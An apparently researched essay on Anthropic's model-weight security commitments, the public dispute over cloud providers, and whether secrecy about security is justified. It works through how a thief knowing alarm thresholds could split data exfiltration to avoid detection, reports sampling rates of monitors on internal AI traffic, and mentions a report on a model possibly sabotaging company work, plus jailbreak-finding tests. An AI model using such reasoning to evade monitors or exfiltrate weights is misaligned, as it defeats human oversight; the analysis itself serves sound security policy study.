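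The timing raises the question of whether Anthropic could have met the earlier wording. It may have met both versions and changed the text because it thought the old requirement was the wrong one. To answer the question, outsiders would need to know what protection Anthropic had against its own engineers on 13 May.

### The dispute over cloud providers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Claude through their cloud services. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. He made the argument in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced the arrangement with Microsoft, and then debated it publicly with Anthropic staff on the forum.

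He first inferred that copies of Claude's weights were in a large number of ordinary data centres, because Claude was available in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds. He thought these data centres were unlikely to have the precautions found in the high-security clouds built for governments.

People at the cloud companies can get to those machines. Habryka argued that if a senior executive approved the theft, a corporate espionage team could alter the access logs or divert a new copy of Claude to a different machine. He doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras in the buildings or access records that the cloud company could not tamper with.

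Physical access would then defeat the usual protections. A company can encrypt weights in storage, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them in memory to run the model, and someone with unlimited access to the machine can try to copy the memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using special hardware to protect data while the processor is working on it. Anthropic had published a paper on how to run models this way, and Habryka said most of the measures in it were not yet standard in data centres. RAND's findings partly support him. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technology promising but not ready for production, and did not require it below SL4.

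Habryka's last premise was that Anthropic had promised to stop such a team. Anthropic listed "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers that ASL-3 should stop, and required its models to meet the same criteria on partners' systems. He argued that none of the exclusions applied. A cloud company's staff were not Anthropic's insiders, and they would not need a state's backing or a new kind of attack. He also did not think the cloud companies could be among the ten or so excluded non-state groups, since too many other organisations would be just as capable.

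He concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach, but he did not think the arrangement was especially reckless. His concern was whether the policy meant anything. He also suspected, with much less confidence, that Microsoft's data centres might be vulnerable to weaker attackers than those he had described.

### What Clinton and Karnofsky replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models. He wrote that it had made no exceptions for cloud partners, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later told him that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

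These two answers are compatible, but together they are less reassuring than the first alone. Anthropic could fully apply ASL-3 in an Amazon data centre and still have no duty to stop an Amazon executive, if ASL-3 excluded that executive from its scope.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, made the second point openly. He thought Habryka's scenario had been out of scope since May. He understood "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, whoever employed them, and cited the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in support. He argued for treating these people as one group because they are all hard to defend against for similar reasons, and because a company has its own interest in keeping the group small and vetted.

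Karnofsky also questioned whether the threat was realistic. He did not believe that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve it, at least until AI became far more capable. Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three had a team able to do it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. But the likelihood of an attempt would not settle whether Anthropic had kept its promise, because a company that says it is protected against corporate spies has to be protected whether or not any of them try.

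More broadly, Karnofsky was mainly concerned about individuals and small groups of terrorists, given what the models could do at the time. He thought that security which kept out most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat, which is closer to SL2 than SL3 on RAND's scale. His view supports a weaker commitment, but the one in force also named corporate spies and organised criminals. His argument also assumes that terrorists would have to steal the weights themselves. If a better-equipped thief took the weights for commercial reasons and they later leaked, terrorists could download them.

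Habryka objected that Karnofsky's reading of "insider" would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he would have expected 50 to 100 from the text. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He added that he had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with such access, and was not sure why the policy referred to access to the systems that process the weights.

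With this clarification, someone who can physically reach a server but has no permission to access the weights on it is not an insider in Karnofsky's sense, so Anthropic did have to keep that person out. Karnofsky accepted this and said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such staff at its partners. He added that this was not his judgement to make and that he did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka still thought Karnofsky was probably wrong, and the exchange ended there.

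### Wording and facts

Habryka has the better case on the part of the dispute that the policy's text can settle. Anthropic defines insider risk in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and its ASL-2 standard covers suppliers separately from Anthropic's own workforce. RAND is less helpful, because its examples of insider threats are usually employees but it does not say that only employees count. Habryka also asked the AI models Claude and Gemini, and their answers supported his reading. Those answers are weak evidence of what Anthropic meant, but they suggest that his reading was not eccentric.

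Anthropic did not have to accept that reading. Where version 2.2 was unintentionally ambiguous, the company was to follow the judgement of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer and try to clarify the text in the next update. Under its own rules, the company could therefore conclude that it had kept a promise that an ordinary reader might think it had broken.

The rest of the dispute depended on facts that no outsider could check. Habryka did not know whether the cloud machines kept the weights encrypted while in use, how many people at each provider could reach them, or whether Anthropic would notice if someone altered the logs. He inferred the answers from the regions where Claude was on sale and from how data centres normally operate. Clinton was in a position to know, but he offered no evidence beyond his word. Even if everyone had accepted Habryka's definition of an insider,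 they would still have disagreed about whether a team at Amazon could get the weights out.

His argument shows that Anthropic's commitment, taken in its ordinary meaning, was broader than the company intended, but not that the protections were inadequate. His conclusion is plausible if the cloud machines were set up as he supposed, but a company with better arrangements that it could not discuss would have looked the same from outside.

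### The rewrite of 2026

During the exchange, Karnofsky said that he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy, and that the dispute had made him doubt whether so much specific detail was a good idea. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest.

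Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers will set the pace and the world may be no safer.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation to the industry |
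|---|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, depending on the attackers |
| Automating the work of top research teams, including in AI | Research projects on new kinds of security, and logs of all critical AI development that AI searches for threats | Security roughly in line with SL4, and protection against insiders with the highest access |

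The recommendation for known weapons is close to Karnofsky's position in November. Anthropic asks developers to argue that individuals and relatively small teams could not do much more harm by stealing the weights, and lists precautions against opportunistic thieves. The policy omits the old list of attackers and no longer mentions corporate espionage teams. Instead, it refers readers to the ASL-3 protections of 2025, which Anthropic promises to maintain or improve.

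For the two more dangerous thresholds, Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations "unilaterally". It makes two conditional promises to delay development and release, but only for models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can already make such a case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. A model that could replace the rare experts in new biological weapons would not trigger either promise, although the recommended security for it is also roughly SL4.

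SL4 may not be enough for what Anthropic wants the industry to achieve. At the research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers show even teams backed by "top-tier states" could not do much more harm by stealing the weights. RAND designed SL4 to stop most standard operations by leading state groups, but a top-tier state that wanted an automated AI researcher would surely make the theft a priority. By RAND's definitions, stopping a priority operation takes SL5. Anthropic partly avoids the problem by excluding any attacker bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, but the gap would remain if the major states stayed outside that regime.

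Anthropic would also not require rival developers bound by the same regime to treat each other as threats to their weights. That would settle Habryka's question about Google, but only once such a regime existed. This threshold also covers insiders who were previously excluded. Anthropic recommends that developers protect against malicious employees and "other insiders" with the highest access, and restrict even the chief executive. The phrase "other insiders" suggests that some insiders are not employees, as Karnofsky had argued, but Anthropic still does not say whether they include a cloud provider's staff.

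Anthropic has since gone further than its written commitments on at least one occasion. Mathur (2026), in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, reports that the company delayed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the protection of its weights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training. Anthropic has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. RAND first asks for isolated storage of the weights at SL4, so the clusters may be a step towards that level. But SL4 also requires four independent layers of defence and every measure from the three levels below.

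## Whether secrecy about security is justified

When Jason Clinton said he could not discuss Anthropic's arrangements with particular cloud companies, he was doing what most security officers would do. Few of them would explain a company's defences to the public, because the public includes thieves. The argument for keeping quiet runs roughly like this:

1. Attackers benefit from knowing how a company protects its model weights.
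2. Outsiders who mean no harm can do little with the same knowledge.
3. Disclosure therefore makes the weights less safe on balance.

Whether secrecy is justified depends on what kind of fact the company is withholding. A company that published the times of its guards' rounds would help burglars and almost nobody else, so secrecy about those times is obviously justified. Disclosing that it employs guards would help burglars little, because they already expect guards.

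### Kerckhoffs's principle

Computer security specialists have long distrusted "security by obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. The classic objection comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. He thought a cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy got hold of it, as long as the key stayed secret.

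CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. First, people can easily use different keys at different times and places, so losing one does limited damage. Second, if the key is random, the defender can calculate how long it would take to guess, whereas nobody can calculate how long a spy would take to learn the design. For example, a machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values of a 128-bit key.

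Some protections for model weights fit the principle well. A company that encrypts its stored weights with a standard algorithm can name the algorithm without weakening the protection, as long as the key stays secret. Anthropic has announced that two people must authorise access to its weights, and a thief who knows this still has to corrupt or fool two people.

The argument for openness applies less well to monitoring. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton administration, compared a hidden pit with a hidden camera. A trespasser who nearly falls into a pit covered with leaves learns where it is and can warn others, but a hidden camera can film a hundred trespassers without any of them finding it. Swire concluded that openness might suit firewalls and mass-market software, but that secrecy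 remains useful for detecting intruders.

The argument against secrecy also applies poorly to staffing. A company can replace a leaked password in minutes, but it can't replace the engineers who approve access to the weights that quickly. Anyone who knows their names knows whom to bribe or impersonate. CITP makes a similar exception for the military, which has to hide a troopship's route because it can't encrypt the ship.

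The principle also doesn't cover what a company should say about weaknesses it hasn't repaired. It is a goal for designers, and real systems fall short of it. Swire argued that if defenders have patched everything they can and a flaw remains, publishing it helps attackers without improving the defence.

Critics of obscurity mostly accept these limits. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, grant that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack. They object to relying mainly on obscurity, but do not ask for every detail to be public. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) defends obscurity more strongly, arguing from a toy model that defenders improve their odds by concealing what kind of opponent they are. It concedes that most security experts dismiss such ideas because attackers can usually reconstruct a hidden algorithm.

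### What attackers can find out for themselves

Secrecy is most useful when attackers can't easily discover what is hidden by trying. Swire looked at whether attackers can attack repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Hackers who attack popular software can do all three, since anyone can buy a copy, experiment on it at home and post the results. Even in 2001, the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers, and a hidden trick that stopped only the first ten would have given little protection.

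People who write jailbreaks are in the same position as those hackers, but someone trying to steal model weights is only partly in that position. The thief can send fake login pages to staff all year with little effort, but encounters the alarms around the weights only after getting inside, and may get just one chance to evade them. A company therefore gains more from hiding its inner defences than from hiding its outer ones.

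The attacker's ability matters too. Swire thought that a defender facing a determined and competent enemy should assume the enemy knows about any known flaw, but that many other hackers were following somebody else's script and gave up when a step failed. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, accepted in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that secrecy keeps "dumb" terrorists in the dark. So a company may get real protection from secrecy against ordinary criminals, but should not count on it against a leading intelligence agency. Secrecy does not help against employees who already know the defences.

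### An example: limits on outgoing data

Anthropic has said publicly that it limits how fast data can leave the computing environments where its model weights are stored, but it has not published the limit. A calculation with invented figures shows why it might reveal that the limit exists but not what it is.

Suppose the weights fill one terabyte. If the network allows 10 megabytes a second out, a thief needs about 28 hours to copy them. Someone who started on Friday evening would finish long before the staff came back on Monday. At one megabyte a second, the same theft takes about 11.6 days, which gives the company much longer to notice.

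A thief gains very little from knowing that a limit exists, since RAND recommends such limits in a public report and a competent thief would expect one. Knowing the settings is far more useful. Suppose the network allows 10 megabytes a second in total, and an alarm sounds if any one machine sends out more than 50 gigabytes in a day. A thief who knows this can avoid the alarm by sending 40 gigabytes a day from each of five machines, and have everything in five days. Without the settings, the thief has to guess how much to send. Too much sets off the alarm, and too little prolongs the theft, which gives the company more time to discover it in some other way.

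The alarm setting is like a key in that the company can change it quickly if it leaks. But it is a weak key, because it has to leave room for normal traffic and an intruder who watches the network for a while can estimate it. A careful company would follow Kerckhoffs's principle and choose a transfer limit that works even if the thief knows every setting. With a strict limit of one megabyte a second for the whole network, the thief still needs 11.6 days, and the secret alarm adds further protection.

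The public mainly needs to know whether a theft would take longer than the company takes to notice it. The company could say that copying its best model out over the network would take at least a week, and that its staff had detected every simulated theft within a day. If the model were a one-terabyte file, a thief could work out from the first figure that the transfer limit was at most about 1.7 megabytes a second, but not the exact limit or the alarm setting. An auditor could check both statements, but they would still leave a lot out. A thief who compressed the file to a quarter of its size would need a quarter of the time, and one who carried it out on a disk would not use the network at all.

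### What outsiders can do with the information

The claim that outsiders can do little with security information is strongest for repairs. If someone finds a flaw in a popular program, its users can install a fix or stop using it, but nobody outside Anthropic can fix Anthropic's servers.

Swire developed this point in a 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. He compared how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Disclosure helps defenders most when they are many independent users whom nobody can order to install a fix or inform without also informing attackers. An army knows who its defenders are and can give them orders, so it gains less from public disclosure. In this respect, an AI company is more like an army than like the makers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, because it can inform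 its staff and cloud partners privately.

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) makes a mathematical case against obscurity that depends on outsiders being allowed to look for flaws. It models hackers who choose between examining an open system and a closed one. Good hackers report the flaws they find, and bad ones exploit or sell them. Closed systems are harder to examine. Bad hackers usually stand to earn more, so they are more willing to make the effort, while good hackers tend to prefer the open system. A hacker's chance of being first to find a flaw depends on their skill relative to everyone else who chose the same system.

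Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to find a flaw first in a closed system than in an open one. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no hacker would gain by choosing differently. The number of hackers needed may be small, because the result depends on it being unlikely that no hacker examines a system. If an average of five hackers examine a system, the chance that none does is below 1%.

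But in this model, an open system is one that outsiders can examine at little cost as well as read about. For instance, the owner might pay honest researchers for reports or promise not to sue them. The proof assumes that at least some good hackers can examine the system at no cost, though Park and Park think open systems would probably be safer even without that condition. A company that published its network design but still prosecuted anyone who tested it would help thieves, while honest researchers would still risk prison. The result is therefore a stronger argument for inviting more researchers to attack a company's systems than for publishing its alarm settings.

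Outsiders can also use information about security for purposes other than repairs. A government that learned that no independent auditor had ever examined a company's security could require an audit. A customer could ask for one, and an employee could object to a launch. Swire calls this the accountability effect of openness, and it can improve security even if no outsider ever works on the system. According to a 2004 account quoted by Park and Park, before researchers routinely published bugs, software companies denied that the flaws existed and didn't bother to fix them, and customers bought the products believing they were secure.

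This history is a serious problem for the argument's conclusion. Secrecy may protect a company's current defences while removing some of the pressure to improve them. An AI company wants to prevent theft because the weights are among its most valuable assets. But that motive is based on the company's own losses, and other people would bear much of the harm if a thief used the model to make a weapon.

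### Sorting the facts by risk and use

A company can publish some details of its security and withhold others. The ratings below are judgements, and some could change depending on a company's circumstances.

| Information | Help to an attacker | Use to the public | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers in scope | Low: identifies whom the company doesn't claim to stop, but not how to get in | High: defines the promise | Publish |
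| Security staffing | Low for a total, high for names and shifts | Modest: indicates effort, not results | Publish totals |
| Audit scope and opinion | Low, if the summary leaves out detailed findings | High: says what somebody independent checked | Publish |
| Number of open exceptions | Low to moderate: confirms that there are gaps to look for | High, if grouped by seriousness and age | Publish grouped counts, after a delay if necessary |
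| Control settings | High: lets a thief plan around them | Low: few readers could interpret them | Give to auditors |
| Unrepaired faults | Very high | High for people at risk, and for everyone after the repair | Tell those who can act, and publish after the repair |

Anthropic has already published a list of attackers and a staffing figure, so publishing either would not be a radical step. Publishing the number of open exceptions is harder to justify. A thief could infer from it that searching might be worthwhile, although Anthropic already revealed that much by disclosing that it has exceptions. The bigger risk is that the public would misread the total, because one exception that gives a contractor direct access to the weights matters more than fifty for laptops with late updates. If outsiders judged companies by the total, companies would also be tempted to redefine what counts as an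 exception. A count of serious exceptions that includes their age, such as "two serious exceptions, neither more than 30 days old", would be harder to misread.

Hall and colleagues describe a working compromise that security researchers already use for faults. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay that allows time for a fix. A company could treat faults in its own network in much the same way. The compromise works less well for a fault that nobody knows how to repair, because the delay has no natural end.

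### Motives other than security

Security is only one reason a company might keep information secret. Swire later distinguished it from the competitive motive, as Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* explains. A company may hide information because disclosing it would help rivals, whether or not it would help thieves.

At least at Anthropic, contracts and trade secrets are documented reasons for withholding information. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on its models' dangers and protections, but may remove material from them. Contracts with third parties, trade secrets, personal privacy and public safety are among the permitted reasons. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason for it, though it warns that the reasons will often be "very high-level". When it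 uses outside reviewers, it will ask them whether the redactions are reasonable.

A contract with Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have prevented Anthropic from describing its security, but this is an inference. It is consistent with Clinton's refusal to discuss particular partnerships, though he did not say what stopped him. Protecting trade secrets is a plausible reason to hide the layout of a training cluster, but a poor reason to hide an auditor's name. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offers a useful test, which is whether competitors already know the information. If they do, the company loses little or no competitive advantage by publishing it.

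Companies may also keep security details secret because they fear liability, though this motive is inferred. If a company says its weights are safe from organised criminals and criminals then steal them, customers and regulators can hold that statement against it. A vaguer promise carries less legal risk. But disclosure can also help in court. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on how much they publish, notes that detailed terms of use give developers an advantage when they defend themselves. It is less clear whether detailed security statements would do the same.

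The evidence on whether companies keep security secret to avoid embarrassment comes from outside AI. Park and Park say that hardware and software vendors use secrecy partly to hide flaws and partly to protect their business interests. AI companies may be hiding weak security in the same way, but their silence doesn't prove it, because a company with excellent security might also say nothing.

There is partial evidence that demand is weak. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what sixteen companies had published about promises they made to the US government. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. The promise to secure model weights had the lowest average score. This pattern suggests that customers rarely ask about weight theft. That would be understandable,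 since a stolen model still works for paying customers, whereas a leak of their own data hurts them directly. Hall and colleagues argue that when people can't meaningfully opt out of a technology, society may need ways to establish trust even if the market doesn't demand them.

All these motives encourage saying less than would be best for everyone else. Swire expected companies with monopoly power to hide too much about their systems, and government agencies to do the same because they face no market pressure.

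### Companies withhold details about deployment too

Secrecy does not explain the whole gap between the two standards, because companies are not especially open about deployment either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies describe their safeguards in general terms, and that none discloses them in a form that outsiders could reproduce.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A full threat model for biological weapons would be useful to a novice trying to make one, because it would describe how a novice might do it and which steps are hardest. Publishing the exact rules a classifier applies could likewise help people write requests that evade it.

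In the summary of its May 2025 report, Anthropic named more security measures than deployment measures. It mentioned its classifiers for deployment, and for security it listed limits on outgoing data, two-person approval, rules for changing systems, and controls on the software that staff devices can run. Someone who read only that summary would learn more about how Anthropic guarded its weights than about how it prevented misuse.

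Outside tests make up for some of what companies leave out about deployment, but nothing similar exists for security. The same amount of secrecy therefore limits public knowledge of security more than of deployment, which is a reason to expect a better justification for secrecy about security.

### Could companies safely say more?

Wang and colleagues think that companies could probably disclose more about how they protect model weights without harming their security, finances or reputation. They had looked for only three things: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Each had been disclosed by at least one company, which suggests to them that others could do the same. They accept that security concerns may explain some of the silence, and that complete openness about protecting weights could undermine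 the protection.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly argues that companies can still become more transparent without sacrificing security or other values. It adds that they already produce much of the relevant information for their own use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that eight of thirteen companies disclosed measures against the theft or leaking of their weights, some for the first time.

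The best argument for secrecy is that the same kind of disclosure can be safe for one company and dangerous for another. A company with a good programme against insider threats loses little by announcing it, but a company that admitted to having none would be telling spies that its employees were worth approaching. Separate facts may also reveal more in combination, and no company in the study had disclosed all three. If a company answered every item on RAND's public list of recommended measures, a thief could see which ones were missing. The lack of visible harm so far doesn't prove much, since a successful thief is unlikely to reveal which disclosures helped.

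This reply is partly convincing, but secrecy protects the companies with the weakest security, which are the ones the public most needs to know about. The reply also becomes less convincing as more companies disclose, because once most have announced an insider programme, spies will infer that the rest may not have one. When a company lacks a basic measure that every serious company should have, the better response is to adopt the measure and then disclose it.

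Wang and colleagues are therefore probably right about broad facts like the ones they looked for. But they asked whether security measures existed, not whether those measures worked. Evidence that a defence works often includes details of how testers tried to beat it, and a company has much better reasons to withhold those details from the public than from an auditor.

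## What companies have published about each standard

Anthropic's May 2025 report on activating ASL-3 allows an unusually direct comparison because it covers both standards for the same model. A reader learns much more about how the deployment safeguards work than about the security safeguards, although the security half is longer, at about eight pages against six, and has more individual measures. It also contains the only percentage in either half that Anthropic measured, the staffing figure of 5.2%.

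### The ASL-3 report, half against half

In the deployment half, Anthropic explains how it built its classifiers. It sorted the uses of its models into three groups: prohibited, possibly legitimate but related to the dangers it was worried about, and clearly acceptable. It calls these categories a constitution. It then generated artificial requests and answers for each group, and trained language models on them to block the harmful exchanges and let the others through. A well-equipped research group could build something similar from this description and the earlier paper by Sharma and colleagues.

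The classifiers have to run while a user is waiting, so Anthropic also uses slower monitors that check conversations afterwards. These perform better, but they can't stop an answer the user has already received. When someone finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic can have a language model generate many variations on it and then train a classifier to block them. In its research, this substantially reduced the success of similar attacks but helped less against unfamiliar ones. Anthropic also works with firms that look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

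Anthropic discusses whether all this is enough in a separate report on its deployment safeguards.

Anthropic explains four of its more than 100 new security controls in some detail. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called this control "preliminary" and did not claim that the limits were low enough in May 2025 to make an undetected theft very difficult, but it expected them to become low enough "over time". It also said that setting the limits had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect intruders.

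Anthropic has also published its rule that two people must authorise access to model weights. The employee requesting access must log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expires after a limited time. Anthropic restricts staff devices to approved programs too, which it says blocks less sophisticated malware.

The last of the four covers changes to the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need extra reviews, every change carries a cryptographic signature, and particular teams are responsible for the critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes, mainly to less sensitive files, which saves engineers time but also gives an AI model a small role in securing these repositories.

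Anthropic covers the rest of its security measures in a few paragraphs that name methods without explaining them, such as network segmentation, encryption, hardware keys, vetted suppliers and intrusion detection. It says it is brief because space is limited and security professionals already know these methods. It does not mention secrecy as a reason, but in the deployment half it says it is withholding its detailed threat models to avoid encouraging misuse.

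Specialists' familiarity with security measures is a better reason for giving less detail about them than lack of space, which is a weak one for an online document, especially since Anthropic published a second report on deployment. Most specialists know what network segmentation is and would learn little from a definition, but they would still want to know how much of Anthropic's network it covers.

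Anthropic ends the deployment half by saying it believes its measures make it robust to persistent misuse, which is the test in the standard. In the security half, it quotes the overall test and presents the standard as implemented, but never says it believes it has passed the test. That half ends with a list of improvements Anthropic still wants to make, such as finding and treating new risks faster and bringing in outside experts more often.

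Anthropic reports that third parties audited the initial design of its ASL-3 security controls and made "important suggestions" for improving it. It also lists four certifications and says it used simulated attacks to discover oversights. It does not publish the auditors' suggestions or what the simulated attacks achieved. The audits evidently found something worth changing, but an outsider can't tell whether it was a minor gap or a flaw that would have given attackers access to the model weights.

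The deployment half of the report also gives few numbers. Anthropic says it reduced wrongful blocking "significantly" and that the classifiers need "moderate" extra computing power. The report alone offers little evidence that either standard worked, but Anthropic had already published the hours, payments and scores from its classifier tests elsewhere.

### Plans that are hard to follow up

When Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, it kept the security part general, saying it had balanced transparency against the need to protect sensitive details. Even so, the plans included 17 kinds of security measure, compared with four layers of deployment safeguards.

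The 2025 report confirms many of these measures, including two-person approval, restrictions on software, central logging and traps for intruders. It omits others, including the sweeps for hidden devices, the fake weights, an executive council to oversee security, and tools that would let researchers work without direct access to the weights. Anthropic may have introduced all of these, since it says the report's list is incomplete.

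The plans were non-binding, so Anthropic was free to drop measures that proved impractical. But a reader comparing the two documents can't tell which measures Anthropic dropped and which it adopted but didn't mention. A list marking each of the 17 measures as "done", "changed" or "dropped" would make this clear, and would reveal little beyond what Anthropic had already published.

### The Risk Reports of 2026

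Anthropic's regular Risk Reports cover all its models together. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic put model weight security in an appendix on pages 100 and 101. It removed the entire preceding appendix, including the title, so readers don't know whether that one was also about security. In another report from the same month, on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic gave about four pages to monitoring and related safeguards and one to weight security.

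Some of this imbalance is reasonable, because a report about sabotage by a model should focus on how the company monitors the model. Page counts don't measure how good the protections are, but they suggest that Anthropic treats weight security as background to its risk assessments.

The second Risk Report, published in August, covers February to July 2026 and is 186 pages long. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a post on a security blog, the Risk Report's appendix on weight security lists ten controls. At least eight had appeared in the 2025 report. Some are now more specific. For example, privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour.

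Anthropic redacted its caveats to six of the ten controls and did not say which six. Anyone relying on one of the controls must therefore assume that it probably has an exception or a weakness. The caveat might concern a few old laptops or a whole data centre. Like a count of open exceptions, the number would be far more useful if Anthropic also said how serious and how old the caveats are.

In the same appendix, Anthropic concedes that it could not stop the sophisticated insiders and state attackers that ASL-3 excludes, and says that no other frontier developer can either. The admission is credible, since Anthropic has no obvious reason to exaggerate its own weakness. The claim about its competitors is harder to assess, because Anthropic presumably can't inspect their security, but it fits RAND's view in 2024 that nobody could yet reach the top security level.

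Anthropic also expects weight security to become more difficult. It is adding computing capacity from several providers, some of which have weaker security than others. It thinks that models are improving faster than defences, which would help attackers. Its own deployment safeguards may also make stealing the weights more attractive, because stricter customer checks and other protections make the service harder to misuse. A company that greatly improves its deployment safeguards may therefore need better security just to keep the overall risk from rising.

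### Where Anthropic does publish numbers

Anthropic can be specific about sensitive defences. According to ai.rud.is, the August document gives the rates at which automated monitors sample the company's internal AI traffic. One monitor checks every response that includes extended reasoning from common agent software. Another checks 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic in which models use tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. The system flags roughly 50 cases a week for researchers to examine.

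Anthropic published these figures even though they could help an employee or a model that wanted to avoid attention. It also admitted that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. It withheld only the specific weaknesses, to keep them out of search engines and training data. An employee of METR had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

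This undermines the general argument that nobody can safely publish figures about a defence. A wrongdoer who knows that the sampling rate is 0.2% can estimate roughly how likely one action is to be seen. Anyone who can exploit that rate already has access to Anthropic's systems, whereas an outsider might use figures about weight security to plan a theft. But that difference does not seem to rule out publishing how quickly staff detect simulated thefts.

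Anthropic has also published results on distillation, which means training an imitation of a model on its answers. RAND counts this as a way of getting around weight security. Anthropic considers an attempt successful if the imitator collects about 10,000 or more exchanges and the model trained on them really improves on tests of high-risk abilities. To make the answers less useful for training, Anthropic replaces some of the model's visible reasoning with shorter summaries.

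Anthropic tested the defences by training other models on transcripts from its own service and measuring how much they improved. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and cyberattack, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone who deliberately tries to get round them.

Anthropic's disclosures about deployment include a serious failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors hired through outside firms used models without the blocking classifiers for biology from May 2025 to April 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, which helps explain why nobody noticed for so long. Anthropic then corrected the "very low" rating it had given the relevant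 risk in February.

The gap opened in the same month that Anthropic reported its classifiers were consistent across environments. That statement was about partners' platforms and may have been accurate for them, but many readers would have taken it to mean that everyone outside a vetted group was using a model protected by classifiers. Ordinary customers could not have discovered the gap, because the contractors accessed the models separately. Published descriptions of security controls could be wrong in the same way, and for just as long, without the company knowing.

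### System cards

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is available only to invited organisations and has fewer restrictions.

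The difference matters for deployment but not for weight security, because the two configurations have identical weights. A thief who copied Fable 5 from an ordinary server would also have Mythos 5. The ordinary servers therefore need security as strong as the company would want for the restricted model.

Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for the next version, Fable 5.1, and reported that METR's outside tests agreed with its own assessment of the model's ability to automate AI research. METR had also reviewed the section on automated research in the first Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR also received answers to more than two dozen questions. This is more access than most outsiders get, but METR used it to assess the danger from automated research,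 not to audit weight security.

### The safety roadmap

Anthropic (2026) also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals and dates for its safety work. The version of 19 October 2026 reports on a deployment goal that Anthropic had just met and restates a broad security goal for July 2027. The two goals are worth comparing because Anthropic set both and decides whether it has met them.

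Anthropic's deployment goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. It built an automated attacker and compared it with the best human submissions on eight questions about biological weapons for each of three generations of classifiers. The automated attacker did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the reward programmes had run for weeks or months.

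The result is impressive, but 24 comparisons on the same eight questions are weaker evidence than 24 separate tests. Anthropic also had a lot of freedom in judging success, because the criterion it had set in February was whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". The figures measure the strength of the attacker and do not show that the classifiers are hard to break. They may even be a reason to worry about the classifiers, since an outsider who built a comparable tool might also find good jailbreaks within two days. Anthropic plans to publish more about the work.

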